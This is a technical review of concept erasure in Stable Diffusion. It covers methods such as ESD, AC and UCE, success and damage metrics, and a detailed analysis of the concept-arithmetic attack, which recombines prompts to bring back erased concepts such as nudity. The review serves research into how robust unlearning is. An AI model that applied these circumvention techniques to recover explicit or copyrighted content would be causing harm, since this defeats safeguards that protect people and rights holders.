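# How well unlearned image models withstand concept arithmetic, weight quantisation and white-box prompt attacks

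## How image models follow a prompt and how a concept is erased from them

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture by removing noise from a random pattern in many small steps. Developers train these models on very large collections of captioned images from the web, so the models also learn to draw things that some people don't want them to draw, such as a living painter's style, a copyrighted character or nudity. Concept erasure, also known as unlearning, is the practice of editing a trained model (the original model) so that it no longer generates one chosen concept (the target concept). The edited model is the unlearned model. Most of the research uses Stable Diffusion, whose weights (the numbers learned during training) anyone can download.

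Editing a trained model became attractive because the alternatives did poorly. Stable Diffusion first shipped with a filter against explicit images, which users who had the code could switch off. For version 2.0, the developers filtered the training data and retrained the model, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, ran 4,703 test prompts through each version. A nudity detector flagged 796 images from version 1.4 and still flagged 417 from version 2.0. Editing takes far less compute than retraining. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, timed four of the methods described below at roughly two to eight minutes each on a single GPU. Gandikota and colleagues also claimed that because erasure changes the weights themselves,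 it "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights".

Three things put that claim in doubt. Concept arithmetic adds and subtracts the steering signals of several prompts until the sum resembles the signal of the erased concept. Quantisation rounds the weights to a coarse grid of values to save memory, which can undo a small edit. An adversarial prompt is optimised until the unlearned model produces the erased concept. When these succeed, it is because the edit suppressed the concept, blocking the usual routes to it without removing the model's ability to draw it.

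### From noise to picture

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) divides Stable Diffusion into three parts. An autoencoder compresses a picture into a much smaller array of numbers, called the latent, and can expand a latent back into a picture. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, called the embedding, with one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). The text encoder comes from CLIP, a separate model that places images and texts in a shared space so that a picture and a fitting caption lie close together. The third part, the noise-prediction network, sits between the other two and generates the image.

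To train this network, developers take the latent of a training image, mix in random noise $\epsilon$ in an amount that depends on a timestep $t$, and have the network predict the noise from the mixture $x_t$, the caption $c$ and the timestep. Training reduces the squared error

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)\|_2^2\,\right],$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction and $\theta$ stands for its weights. Generation runs the other way. It starts from pure noise, and at each step (50 is a common number) the network predicts the noise and the sampler takes some of it out. The decoder then turns the final latent into a picture.

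The prompt enters the network through its cross-attention layers. At each position in the partly generated image, each of these layers computes a query vector from the image features there. Two matrices, $W_k$ and $W_v$, turn every token vector $c_i$ into a key $k_i = W_k c_i$ and a value $v_i = W_v c_i$. The layer compares the query with all the keys, converts the match scores into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted sum of the values. If the prompt contains "zebra", the value for that token may get most of the weight at positions where the animal is forming.

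All the text passes through $W_k$ and $W_v$, so they are an obvious place to edit, but they do not hold all of the model's information about a concept. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of a car, only one of which was generated from a prompt containing the word "car". The contribution of cross-attention depended on whether the word was in the prompt, but the self-attention layers, which pass information between parts of the image, contributed to the car's features in both pictures.

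Prompts steer only weakly without a further device, classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. Their models drew pictures from a class label, such as a breed of dog, and during training they withheld the label from a random share of the examples, so that one network learned to predict noise both with a label and without one. In a text-to-image model the prompt takes the place of the label. At generation time the sampler asks for both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

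$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing, t) + s\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing, t)\bigr].$$

The sampler subtracts the prediction without the prompt from the prediction with it, multiplies the difference by the scale $s$, and adds the result to the prediction without the prompt. Here $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt. (Ho and Salimans write the formula with a strength $w$ that equals $s - 1$.) Suppose the network predicts 0.20 for one number in the latent without the prompt and 0.24 with it. At a scale of 7.5, which Gandikota and colleagues used in some of their tests, the sampler works with 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.50. The scaled difference is the guidance. Broadly, it points toward pictures that are easier to recognise as $c$, and a higher scale gives a closer match but less variety.

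### What each erasure method changes

Gandikota and colleagues turned guidance against the concept. Their method, ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), aims at a model whose probability of producing an image $x$ is the original probability divided by $P(c \mid x)^\eta$, the original model's implicit judgement that $x$ shows the target concept $c$, raised to a strength $\eta$. In terms of noise predictions that becomes a training target which the original model can supply by itself. With $\theta^*$ for the frozen original weights and $\theta$ for the weights under edit, the objective, as *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes it out, is

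$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ESD}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\| \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \Bigl(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, \varnothing, t) - \eta\,\bigl[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, \varnothing, t)\bigr]\Bigr)\right\|_2^2\right].$$

Training requires the concept's name but no image dataset. At each step, the model being edited partly generates an image of the concept, and the frozen original predicts the noise in it with and without the name. The difference between these two predictions is the guidance. The edited model is trained to match the original's prediction without the name, minus $\eta$ times this guidance. If the edited model's prediction without a prompt stays the same, its guidance for "zebra" becomes $-\eta$ times the original value and so points away from zebras.

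ESD comes in two versions. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, so the erasure depends on the prompt's wording. This suits removing a named artist's style. ESD-u trains the other layers and acts on the concept whether or not the prompt mentions it, so Gandikota and colleagues preferred it for removing nudity and whole object classes.

The method of Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, gives the model something to draw instead. Ablating Concepts, or AC, retrains the model so that a prompt with the target concept leads to the same noise prediction as a prompt with a broader or similar anchor concept $a$:

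$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AC}} = \mathbb{E}\left[w_t\,\bigl\|\,\mathrm{sg}\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, a, t)\bigr] - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)\,\bigr\|\right].$$

The noisy latent $x_t$ comes from an image that the original model drew for the anchor prompt, $w_t$ weights the timesteps, and sg (stop-gradient) means that training holds the anchor prediction fixed and changes only the target prediction. Strictly, the anchor prediction should come from a frozen copy of the original model. To save memory, Kumari and colleagues did without this copy by assuming that the model's behaviour on the anchor hardly changes during the edit, and they added the ordinary training loss on anchor images to limit any change. A variant trains the model directly on mismatched pairs, such as an anchor image with a caption that names the target, but it converged more slowly and did more harm to related concepts. In *Concept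 Arithmetics for Circumventing Concept Inhibition in Diffusion Models*, Petsiuk and Saenko (2024) tested AC with "horse" as the anchor for "zebra" and "city hall" as the anchor for "church".

UCE, presented in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023), needs no training run. It computes new matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$ with a single formula, the solution to a least-squares problem. The new matrices are chosen so that the target's embedding yields the keys and values of a replacement (a generic word such as "art", or the empty prompt), while a list of other concepts keep their original keys and values. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes UCE as applicable to any architecture that uses linear cross-attention projections.

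Other methods restrict the edit to weights that seem to matter for the concept. SalUn picks them once, before training starts, by how strongly the noise-prediction error for the target concept responds to each weight, and then retrains only those weights to associate the concept with harmless images. Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, class SLUG as a training-free edit of selected neurons or layers. Their own method, TRuST, rests on the observation that the set of relevant weights shifts with every update. It therefore selects the weights afresh after each step, by their effect on how well the generated image matches the concept's name, and pushes down either their number or their influence. (Erasure with adversarial training, in which the edit has to withstand attacks while it is under way, is a further family.)

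Papers still usually use the methods from 2023 for comparison. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026), for example, includes ESD, AC and UCE in its experiments. But papers can use different training settings for the same method, so a result for ESD in one paper may not hold in another. Gandikota and colleagues trained ESD for 1,000 updates, while the 2026 experiments use 200 updates with a learning rate ten times as high.

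### What a user can reach

The attacks open to a user depend on how much of the system they can access. A user with only a prompt box can reword the request or paste in an adversarial prompt that somebody else prepared. Kumari and colleagues found that even a small misspelling could defeat a version of AC that changed only the text embedding, whereas the version that changed cross-attention withstood such misspellings.

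Some services accept several weighted prompts at once. The sampler computes a guidance term for each prompt and adds or subtracts it as the user directs, a procedure known as compositional inference. Concept arithmetic requires only this kind of access. Petsiuk and Saenko, who devised the attack, cited the multi-prompt features of Midjourney and Stability AI as examples, and stressed that their method requires no optimisation or access to the weights.

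A user who has the full weights can compute gradients, which show how the output would change with each small change to the prompt, and use them to search systematically for an adversarial prompt. An attack that uses weights or gradients is called a white-box attack. Mansi and colleagues call such an attacker an adaptive adversary, whereas a static adversary prepares prompts without any knowledge of the model. If the search produces words, the attacker can share them with people who can only type prompts. If it produces an embedding, a list of numbers that need not correspond to any text, using it requires access to the model's internals.

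Quantisation also requires access to the weights, but the person doing it may have no interest in the erased concept. A company that hosts an unlearned model might store it at low precision to save memory, and all its users would then be prompting the quantised version.

Anyone who downloads an open model has all three kinds of access. They can enter prompts, run compositional inference with existing code, and compute any gradients. A defence that works only when users are limited to entering prompts therefore offers little protection for open models, which were the case that the early papers on erasure addressed.

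### How researchers measure success

The standard measure of an attack is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that produce an image in which a detector finds the target concept. The usual detector for nudity is NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts. For objects, an ordinary image classifier can be the detector. Kumari and colleagues, who erased styles and individual characters, used the CLIP score, which is CLIP's measure of the similarity between an image and a text, in this case the name of the erased concept. They also used CLIP accuracy, which is how often CLIP rates the image as closer to the target concept than to the anchor.

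An average CLIP score can hide the fact that an erased concept has returned. Petsiuk and Saenko give the example of two pairs of images, one scoring 0.5 and 0.5 and the other 0.1 and 0.9. Both pairs average 0.5, but the first may not show the concept at all, while one image in the second shows it clearly. They instead counted the share of images that score above a chosen percentile of the original model's scores, which also adjusts for CLIP matching some concepts more easily than others.

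An ASR needs a baseline, whichever detector is used. Gandikota and colleagues made ten ESD-u models, each with one object class erased. They prompted each model for 500 images of every class, without any attack, and counted how often a standard classifier's top prediction was the class in the prompt.

| Erased class | Recognised before erasure | Recognised after erasure | Other nine classes, before and after |
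|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 73.8% | 54.2% | 78.7% → 71.6% |
| Cassette player | 15.6% | 0.6% | 85.1% → 64.5% |
| Golf ball | 97.4% | 5.8% | 76.1% → 65.6% |
| French horn | 99.6% | 0.4% | 75.8% → 49.4% |
| Average of all ten | 78.2% | 12.6% | 78.2% → 63.2% |

A plain request for a church already succeeds 54% of the time on the church model, so an attack with an ASR of 54% would have achieved nothing. The edit tended to remove the crosses and leave the buildings. The classifier recognised the cassette player in only 15.6% of the original model's images, so an attack that fully restored the concept might still score about 16%.

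The detector's own mistakes matter most when the rates are low. Take some invented figures. An attack on a model without zebras makes 1,000 attempts, and the detector flags 120 images: an ASR of 12%. On 1,000 plain requests for a zebra it flags 90, or 9%. Checks on images of known content show that the detector finds 90% of real zebras and also flags 5% of images that contain none. The true share of zebras is then

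$$\frac{\text{flagged share} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}},$$

which gives (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 8.2% under attack and (0.09 − 0.05) / 0.85 ≈ 4.7% without. The attack added about 3.5 percentage points, and the headline figure was 12%. Had the false-alarm rate been 9%, the plain requests would have produced no zebras at all, and the attack about 3.7%. Even this correction assumes that the detector errs equally often on both sets of images, which is doubtful when an attack produces strange ones.

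Real detectors are not obviously better than the invented one. Chen and colleagues had three people label each of 8,015 generated images for nudity, and NudeNet matched the majority label in 81.8% of cases. People found nudity in only 16% of the images, so a detector that never flagged nudity would have been right 84% of the time. If the 81.8% figure covers the whole set, NudeNet's false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 3% to about 22%.

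The missing baseline is also a practical problem. Mansi and colleagues count I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts, among their attacks and report success rates of 17.8% for AC and 14.0% for ESD. According to Chen and colleagues, the I2P prompts come from Lexica, a website that stores users' prompts and images, so nobody wrote them to defeat an unlearned model. The original model reaches 17.9% on the same prompts, so AC's edit hardly affected what they produce, and its 17.8% doesn't measure resistance to attack.

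Estimates of how much ESD reduces nudity on the I2P prompts also differ widely. Gandikota and colleagues found that the edit cut the number of flagged images from 796 to 134, a fall of 83%. Chen and colleagues, who detected nudity by asking an image-and-language model yes-or-no questions, measured 72% for ESD-u and 48% for ESD-x when the edit targeted the single word "nudity". Mansi and colleagues used NudeNet with their own list of what counts as unsafe, and their figures imply a fall of about 22%. The tests use different versions of the method and different detection rules, and either difference could account for much of the gap. ASRs from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

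### How researchers measure damage

An edit can also degrade images unrelated to the erased concept. To check for this, researchers usually generate images from thousands of everyday captions in the COCO dataset and report two metrics. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of the generated images with those of real photographs, and lower is better. The CLIP score measures how well each image matches its caption. Higher is better here, whereas a lower score is better when testing whether the concept has been erased.

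In the UCE experiments, erasing 100 artists changed the model's FID and CLIP score only slightly, but erasing 500 made both much worse. FID rose from 14.49 in the original model to 15.09 after 100 artists and 72.40 after 500, while the CLIP score fell from 31.32 to 30.08 and then 21.06.

Averages over everyday captions can miss harm to concepts close to the target. The last column of the table above shows that erasing the French horn lowered accuracy on the other nine classes by 26 percentage points. Stronger erasure tends to do more harm. When Gandikota and colleagues used ESD to erase nudity at strengths $\eta$ of 1, 3 and 10, they eliminated 83%, 88% and 92% of it, while accuracy on images of unrelated objects fell by 7%, 14% and 34%.

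Damage to a model's general image quality can make it look more resistant than it is, because a model that draws everything badly will also draw zebras badly, and the detector will recognise fewer of them, which lowers the ASR. In the comparison by Mansi and colleagues, SalUn resists several attacks far better than ESD does, but it shifts the FID by 27.31, against 1.47 for ESD, and lowers the CLIP score on ordinary prompts from 31.3 to 26.2. Some of its apparent resistance may simply be due to poorer pictures.

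## Why adding and subtracting prompts can rebuild an erased concept

Researchers usually test an unlearned model by asking for the erased concept by name. Concept arithmetic gets around the edit by combining other prompts that the edit may have left mostly intact, chosen so that everything except the target cancels. Petsiuk and Saenko's main example is a cake in the shape of a zebra, minus a cake. If the edit changed the guidance for "zebra" but barely touched the guidance for a zebra-shaped cake, subtracting the cake should leave something close to the original guidance for a zebra.

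Petsiuk and Saenko turn this intuition into a short mathematical argument. The algebra is simple, and most of the doubt concerns its assumptions.

### What the argument assumes

Let $g^*(c)$ be the original model's guidance for a concept $c$, and let $g(c)$ be the unlearned model's. Each is a vector with as many entries as the latent. Both also depend on the noisy latent and the timestep, which the notation omits. Let $c_t$ be the target concept and $c_d$ a harmless "detour" concept, such as a cake.

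Petsiuk and Saenko assume that guidance is linear, so that the guidance for a combination of concepts is the sum of the guidance for each:

$$g^*(c_1 \pm c_2) = g^*(c_1) \pm g^*(c_2).$$

In their example, the guidance for "sports car" equals the guidance for "car" plus the guidance for "fast". One reason to expect something like this is that guidance approximates the gradient of $\log P(c \mid x)$, the direction in which the image $x$ most quickly becomes recognisable as $c$. If, for a given image, fitting the description "car" is independent of fitting the description "fast", the probability of fitting both is the product of the two probabilities. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, so the gradients add. Compositional inference uses the same reasoning to draw a picture that satisfies two prompts, or one that satisfies the first and avoids the second.

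They then describe the edit as a mixture of old and new guidance:

$$g(c) = \lambda(c)\,y_0 + \bigl(1-\lambda(c)\bigr)\,g^*(c).$$

Here $y_0$ is the guidance that the erasure method substitutes for the target's. For AC with "horse" as the anchor, $y_0$ is the original guidance for "horse". For ESD it is a negative multiple of the target's own guidance, and for UCE with the empty prompt as the replacement it is zero. The degree of modification, $\lambda(c)$, is 1 where the replacement is complete and 0 where the edit changed nothing. An ideal edit would have $\lambda = 1$ at the target and 0 at every unrelated concept.

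The last assumption, which Petsiuk and Saenko call a hypothesis, is that the degree of modification falls with distance from the target:

$$\lambda(c) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{|c - c_t|}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $|c - c_t|$ is the distance between the two embeddings and $\sigma$ sets the rate of decay. They expect this because the erasure methods optimise the model's output only at the target, or at the target and a few neighbours. Nothing in the training objective says what should happen to a zebra-shaped cake.

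### How a detour recovers the guidance

Write $\lambda_+$ for the degree of modification at the combined concept (the zebra-shaped cake) and $\lambda_d$ for the degree at the detour (the cake). Inserting the mixture formula and using linearity gives

$$\begin{aligned}
g(c_t + c_d) - g(c_d) &= \lambda_+ y_0 + (1-\lambda_+)\bigl[g^*(c_t) + g^*(c_d)\bigr] - \lambda_d y_0 - (1-\lambda_d)\,g^*(c_d) \\
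&= (1-\lambda_+)\,g^*(c_t) + (\lambda_+ - \lambda_d)\bigl[y_0 - g^*(c_d)\bigr].
\end{aligned}$$

The first term of the result is the original guidance for the target, somewhat shortened. The second is an error that pushes toward the replacement and away from the detour. Under the decay hypothesis, both $\lambda_+$ and $\lambda_d$ go to zero as the detour moves farther from the target, so the error vanishes and the whole expression approaches $g^*(c_t)$. This is proposition P1. The same algebra covers the reverse attack, which subtracts something from the target and then adds it back.

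An example in three dimensions shows how much depends on $\lambda_+$. Let the original guidance be (1, 0, 0) for the target, (0, 1, 0) for the anchor and (0, 0, 1) for the detour, and suppose that the edit left the detour alone. The original guidance for the combined concept is (1, 0, 1). If $\lambda_+ = 0.2$, the unlearned model's version is

$$0.2\,(0,1,0) + 0.8\,(1,0,1) = (0.8,\ 0.2,\ 0.8).$$

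Subtracting the detour leaves (0.8, 0.2, −0.2), whose cosine with the target's guidance is 0.94. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. The cosine drops to 0.58 at $\lambda_+ = 0.5$ and to 0.08 at $\lambda_+ = 0.9$, where the difference is (0.1, 0.9, −0.9). At 0.9, the attack recovers almost nothing of the zebra and mostly steers toward the horse and away from cake.

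The error depends on the gap between $\lambda_+$ and $\lambda_d$, so the attack can find the right direction even when the edit is strong. If the edit had changed the combined concept and the detour equally, with $\lambda = 0.5$ for both, the difference would be (0.5, 0, 0), which is shorter than the original guidance but points directly at the target.

To keep control of the scene, the attacker adds the reconstructed guidance to that of an ordinary prompt, such as a zebra in a field. That prompt still carries the effect of the edit. If its guidance is (0.1, 0.9, 0), as it would be with $\lambda = 0.9$, adding (0.8, 0.2, −0.2) gives (0.9, 1.1, −0.2), with a cosine of 0.63. The sum is still closer to the horse than to the zebra. By Proposition P2, the attacker can strengthen the reconstruction by using several detours at once, because each adds another copy of the target's guidance while their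 errors point in different directions. With three detours that are each as good as the first, the total has a cosine of 0.85.

### Attacks that skip the subtraction or the detour

Proposition P3 states that moving away from the target in any direction lowers the degree of modification, so $\lambda(c_t \pm c_d) < \lambda(c_t)$. This follows directly from the decay law. At the target the distance is zero and $\lambda = \exp(0) = 1$, while at any other point the distance is positive and $\lambda$ is smaller. (Petsiuk and Saenko's proof places the target, the combined concept and the detour in order along a line. Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions and no such order, but the result does not need one.)

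An attacker can therefore use the combined concept without subtracting anything. In the example with $\lambda_+ = 0.2$, this gives (0.8, 0.2, 0.8), which contains as much cake as zebra. Petsiuk and Saenko note that the cake sometimes takes over the image completely. But the extra content does not always matter. If the erased concept were "fruits", an attacker could ask for the wider category "fruits and vegetables" or the narrower "apple", and either image might count as a success. P3 also doesn't specify how large the reduction must be. A fall in $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.99 would satisfy it and leave the attacker with 1% of the original guidance.

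Proposition P4 applies to methods such as AC, where $y_0 = g^*(c_a)$ for an anchor $c_a$. The attacker subtracts the anchor from the target:

$$\begin{aligned}
g(c_t) - g(c_a) &= \lambda(c_t)\,g^*(c_a) + \bigl(1-\lambda(c_t)\bigr)g^*(c_t) - g^*(c_a) \\
&= \bigl(1-\lambda(c_t)\bigr)\bigl[g^*(c_t) - g^*(c_a)\bigr].
\end{aligned}$$

So "zebra" minus "horse" keeps its original direction and only becomes shorter. This follows directly, without assuming linearity. Petsiuk and Saenko require the edit to leave the anchor's guidance unchanged, which always holds in their model because mixing the anchor's guidance with itself changes nothing.

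With $\lambda(c_t) = 0.9$, the difference in the example is (0.1, −0.1, 0), a tenth of the original vector. With $\lambda(c_t) = 1$, the difference is zero, and it remains zero at any guidance scale. The decay law as written makes $\lambda$ exactly 1 at the target, so if the law were right, this attack could never work. Its success in experiments means that the edit was incomplete at the target. Multiplying the law by a constant slightly below 1 would remove the conflict but add another unknown quantity.

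### Where the assumptions are weak

Petsiuk and Saenko claim linearity only "for some points" in the space of concepts, and they don't measure where it holds. A zebra-shaped cake is an awkward case for linearity because it isn't actually a zebra, whereas a fast car is both fast and a car. Subtracting "cake" could leave the guidance for an animal made of icing rather than a real zebra. They chose "zebra-shaped cake" because it keeps the combined concept closer to "cake", and so farther from the edit, than "cake and zebra" would. But the wording that lowers $\lambda_+$ may also make linearity less accurate.

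Even unedited, Stable Diffusion often fails to combine concepts. *Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei et al., 2026) tested version 1.4 on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether an image contains what the prompt describes. It scored 0.925 out of 1 on prompts with one object and 0.351 on prompts with two. The gap would probably be smaller if the guidance for a two-object prompt were reliably the sum of two full-strength terms. This isn't a direct test of linearity, since even an exact sum can fail to produce both objects.

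In *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient*, Cai, Tan and Asif (2024) erased the unusual concept "avocado chair" with their method SLUG and found that the model also became worse at drawing avocados and chairs. They suspect that the model treats the composite as the sum of its parts, which would support linearity. But the result also means that an edit can spread from a composite to its parts, which could weaken the attack because it depends on some parts staying intact.

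The decay hypothesis has some qualitative support. Petsiuk and Saenko erased R2-D2, the robot from *Star Wars*, and then asked for its companion C-3PO and for a cat on a bench. The ESD-u model often failed to draw C-3PO and produced less detailed images. It also lost the cat in some images, but the damage was clearly smaller. UCE added gold textures to the backgrounds of many C-3PO images and had little effect on the cat. Both methods did more damage near the erased concept than far from it, as the hypothesis predicts, but sample images at two distances cannot establish an exponential law. The paper's supplement illustrates the decay with the squared distance, which would keep the degree of modification $\lambda$ high for longer near the target and then make it fall faster. For $\sigma = 1$, $\lambda$ at a distance of 0.5 would be 0.61 under the law in the main text and 0.78 under the squared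 version. At a distance of 2, it would be 0.14 and 0.02 respectively.

Strong edits can also affect concepts unrelated to the target. Komaei Koma and colleagues erased nudity with a range of methods and found that some of the resulting models could no longer draw "a green banana and a brown dog" properly. In such models, concept arithmetic may be affected even when it uses prompts far from the erased concept.

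P1 concerns the limit as the distance between detour and target grows without bound. In a real model, this distance has a maximum because the text encoder accepts prompts of limited length from a fixed vocabulary, so there are finitely many embeddings. The combined concept must also express the target somehow, which restricts how far away it can be. The relevant quantity is therefore the value of $\lambda_+$ at distances that prompts can reach, which neither the proof nor the experiments give.

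The mixture formula is also doubtful. Petsiuk and Saenko write that one can find $\lambda$ by solving the equation, but the latent in Stable Diffusion 1.4 contains 16,384 numbers at the usual image size, so there are 16,384 equations for one unknown. They have a common solution only if the edit moved the guidance along the straight line between $g^*(c)$ and $y_0$. The gold backgrounds suggest that UCE also moved it in directions unrelated to R2-D2 or the replacement. $\lambda$ could also differ between steps of the same image, because guidance depends on the noisy latent and the timestep.

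Distance between text embeddings may be a poor measure of how related two prompts are. In *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*, Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026) derived two sets of directions from six short prompts about a concept, one from the text embeddings and the other from the outputs of the cross-attention layers during generation. They then trained the same kind of simple classifier on each set to pick out other, more varied prompts about the same concept. The classifier that used the attention outputs found about five times as many. Prompts that describe the same thing can apparently lie in different parts of the text space, so an edit fitted to a few phrasings might miss others for reasons unrelated to a smooth decay.

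The attack can still work whenever the combined prompt carries some usable guidance for the target, whatever the shape of $\lambda$. So a successful attack cannot confirm the theory behind it, and the theory can't predict which edits will resist the attack.

### What the experiments found

Petsiuk and Saenko ran all their experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with five random seeds for each prompt. They compared ordinary generation with the original model, ordinary generation with the unlearned model, and compositional inference with the unlearned model under three attacks.

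| | Nudity | Objects and characters |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure methods | ESD-u, UCE, Selective Amnesia | AC (100 and 200 steps), ESD-u, UCE |
| Prompts | 95 from I2P | 20 for each of 15 concepts |
| Images per condition | 475 | 1,500 |
| Measure | Images in which NudeNet finds a given body part | Normalised reproduction rate |

Like AC, Selective Amnesia retrains the model toward an anchor, but it works on whole images rather than noise predictions. For nudity, Petsiuk and Saenko kept only the I2P prompts with a nudity rating above 50%. They left out AC because it had no established procedure for erasing nudity. They also left out Safe Latent Diffusion, which suppresses unsafe content by subtracting a guidance term during generation, because a user who can add and subtract prompts can cancel that term.

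The attacks on nudity used a detour with subtraction (P1), a broader concept and a narrower one (both P3). All three edits greatly reduced the number of flagged images under ordinary generation, but the attacks brought many of them back. In some cases the attacked model produced more flagged images than the original, though the comparison is not quite fair because the original received only the I2P prompt, while the attacked model was also guided toward nudity. The experiments did not include the same attack on the original model, which would be needed to measure how much the edit still suppressed nudity.

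For objects, Petsiuk and Saenko used the ten classes from the ESD experiments, such as church and golf ball, and added academic gown, paper towel, zebra, R2-D2 and Snoopy. They had a language model write ten short and ten longer prompts for each class. They tested one detour, three detours together, and the target minus the anchor (P4).

They measured the results with their normalised reproduction rate, the share of images with a CLIP score above percentile $p$ of the original model's scores. The original model therefore has a rate of $1-p$, which is 40% at $p = 0.6$ and 10% at $p = 0.9$. This makes the rate easy to misread at high percentiles. If 6 of 100 zebra images generated under attack exceed the threshold for $p = 0.9$, the rate is only 6%, but that is 60% of the original model's rate.

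The results are given only as bar charts, without the underlying numbers, so only the broad pattern can be reported safely. Averaged over the concepts, the attacks raised the reproduction rate for every erasure method and at every percentile in the main chart (0.6 to 0.9). The axes end at about the original model's rate, which implies that no attack on objects had an average rate much higher than that.

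AC was the most vulnerable. After the recommended 100 training steps, the attacks undid much of the erasure. For "zebra", ordinary generation gave very few high-scoring images at any percentile, while the target-minus-anchor attack gave many. After 200 steps the attacks still worked, but less well. This drop fits P4, since more training should bring $\lambda(c_t)$ closer to 1 and leave a shorter remainder. It also fits the detour attacks if longer training raises $\lambda_+$ too, but two training lengths are not enough to separate these effects.

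ESD-u and UCE resisted the attacks better. Petsiuk and Saenko report that the attacks still raised both methods' rates "manyfold", sometimes from no images to several, but a manyfold increase from near zero can still be a small number of images. These two methods also did more damage to other concepts, as the C-3PO images show, while AC with 200 steps preserved image quality but was easier to attack. The comparison is approximate because Petsiuk and Saenko used each method's own generation settings, and the original model's scores differ slightly between them.

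A high CLIP score does not always mean the model drew the requested animal or object. For example, a zebra-shaped cake should score well for "zebra". One of the three detours goes through written text, and CLIP is known to match a picture of a written word with the word itself. Subtracting the detour is supposed to prevent such images, but where it fails, the image could still score well and be counted as a success. The target-minus-anchor attack avoids this problem because it has no detour.

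It is also hard to tell how much of the recovery comes from the arithmetic itself. Every attack adds guidance for something related to the target, so stronger guidance alone could explain some of the effect. Petsiuk and Saenko point out that if the replacement concept is the empty prompt, the target-minus-anchor attack just adds the target's own guidance a second time. They edited their UCE models without a replacement concept, so this applies to the attack on those models. Testing the unlearned models with the target prompt at a higher guidance scale would have shown how much of the concept repetition alone can recover.

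### Defences and what they may cost

According to Petsiuk and Saenko, a defence has to break the decay hypothesis by changing the guidance for all concepts, including those far from the target. They argue that protecting only against optimised prompts won't be enough, because those prompts exploit gaps close to the target, whereas concept arithmetic moves away from it. That is plausible, but they didn't test any erasure method that uses adversarial training, which might also widen the region around the target where $\lambda$ is high.

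Being global is not enough by itself. On their conference poster, Petsiuk and Saenko contrast local edits with a global rule that subtracts the target's guidance everywhere, $g(c) = g^*(c) - g^*(c_t)$. A plain request for the target then produces no guidance at all. But under their own linearity assumption, the detour attack gives

$$g(c_t + c_d) - g(c_d) = g^*(c_d) - \bigl[g^*(c_d) - g^*(c_t)\bigr] = g^*(c_t),$$

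which is the full original guidance. A shift that is the same for every concept disappears in any subtraction.

A better global edit would remove the target's direction from every concept that contains it. In the three-dimensional example, this means setting the first coordinate to zero everywhere. The combined concept becomes (0, 0, 1), and subtracting the detour leaves the zero vector. No sum or difference of the edited vectors can point toward the target. But real concepts are not at right angles to each other. If the guidance for "horse" were (0.6, 0.8, 0), because horses and zebras have much in common, the edit would shorten it by a fifth and change its direction.

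CASE, a method from Moon and colleagues, comes close to this idea. It collects the outputs of each cross-attention layer while the model draws the target, finds the directions in which they vary most, and removes those directions through a fixed change to the key and value matrices. A second set of directions, from concepts that should survive, limits the removal. For three cartoon characters, the edit cut the average share of images with the erased character from 85.5% to 7.7%, while recognition of nine other characters fell from 66.3% to 59.8%. For nudity, where Moon and colleagues specified no concepts to protect, their measure of how well nearby concepts survive fell from 0.609 to 0.402. A direction removed inside the attention layers may also still appear in the final guidance, because the network then processes the layers' outputs nonlinearly.

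Komaei Koma and colleagues looked more widely at what strong erasure can damage. They used harmless prompts from T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark for combining colours, shapes, textures, numbers and positions, to compare the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 with versions from which 17 methods and variants had erased nudity. They measured erasure on 200 I2P prompts. They also had a language model remove the nudity from these prompts, for example changing "a naked man" to "a man", and checked how well the images matched the new text. The table below gives a selection of the results.

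| Method | Erasure on I2P | Combining concepts | Rewritten prompts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0.321 | 0.273 | 17.87 |
| SPM | 59.0% | 0.322 | 0.265 | 18.04 |
| UCE | 93.5% | 0.324 | 0.268 | 18.24 |
| ESD | 93.0% | 0.287 | 0.248 | 17.96 |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.321 | 0.233 | 18.34 |
| ADV | 100% | 0.203 | 0.097 | 18.48 |
| SalUn | 100% | 0.166 | 0.070 | 22.97 |
| EraseDiff | 100% | 0.052 | 0.020 | 73.11 |

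Komaei Koma and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between erasure and the ability to combine concepts. The methods at the extremes fit this pattern, but ACE erased almost everything with no loss in its average score for combining concepts. Its score for the relative position of objects, the category that fell most across all methods, dropped by 31%. The usual FID check misses much of the damage. For ADV, which uses adversarial training, FID rose only from 17.87 to 18.48, while the combining score fell by 37% and the score on rewritten prompts by 65%.

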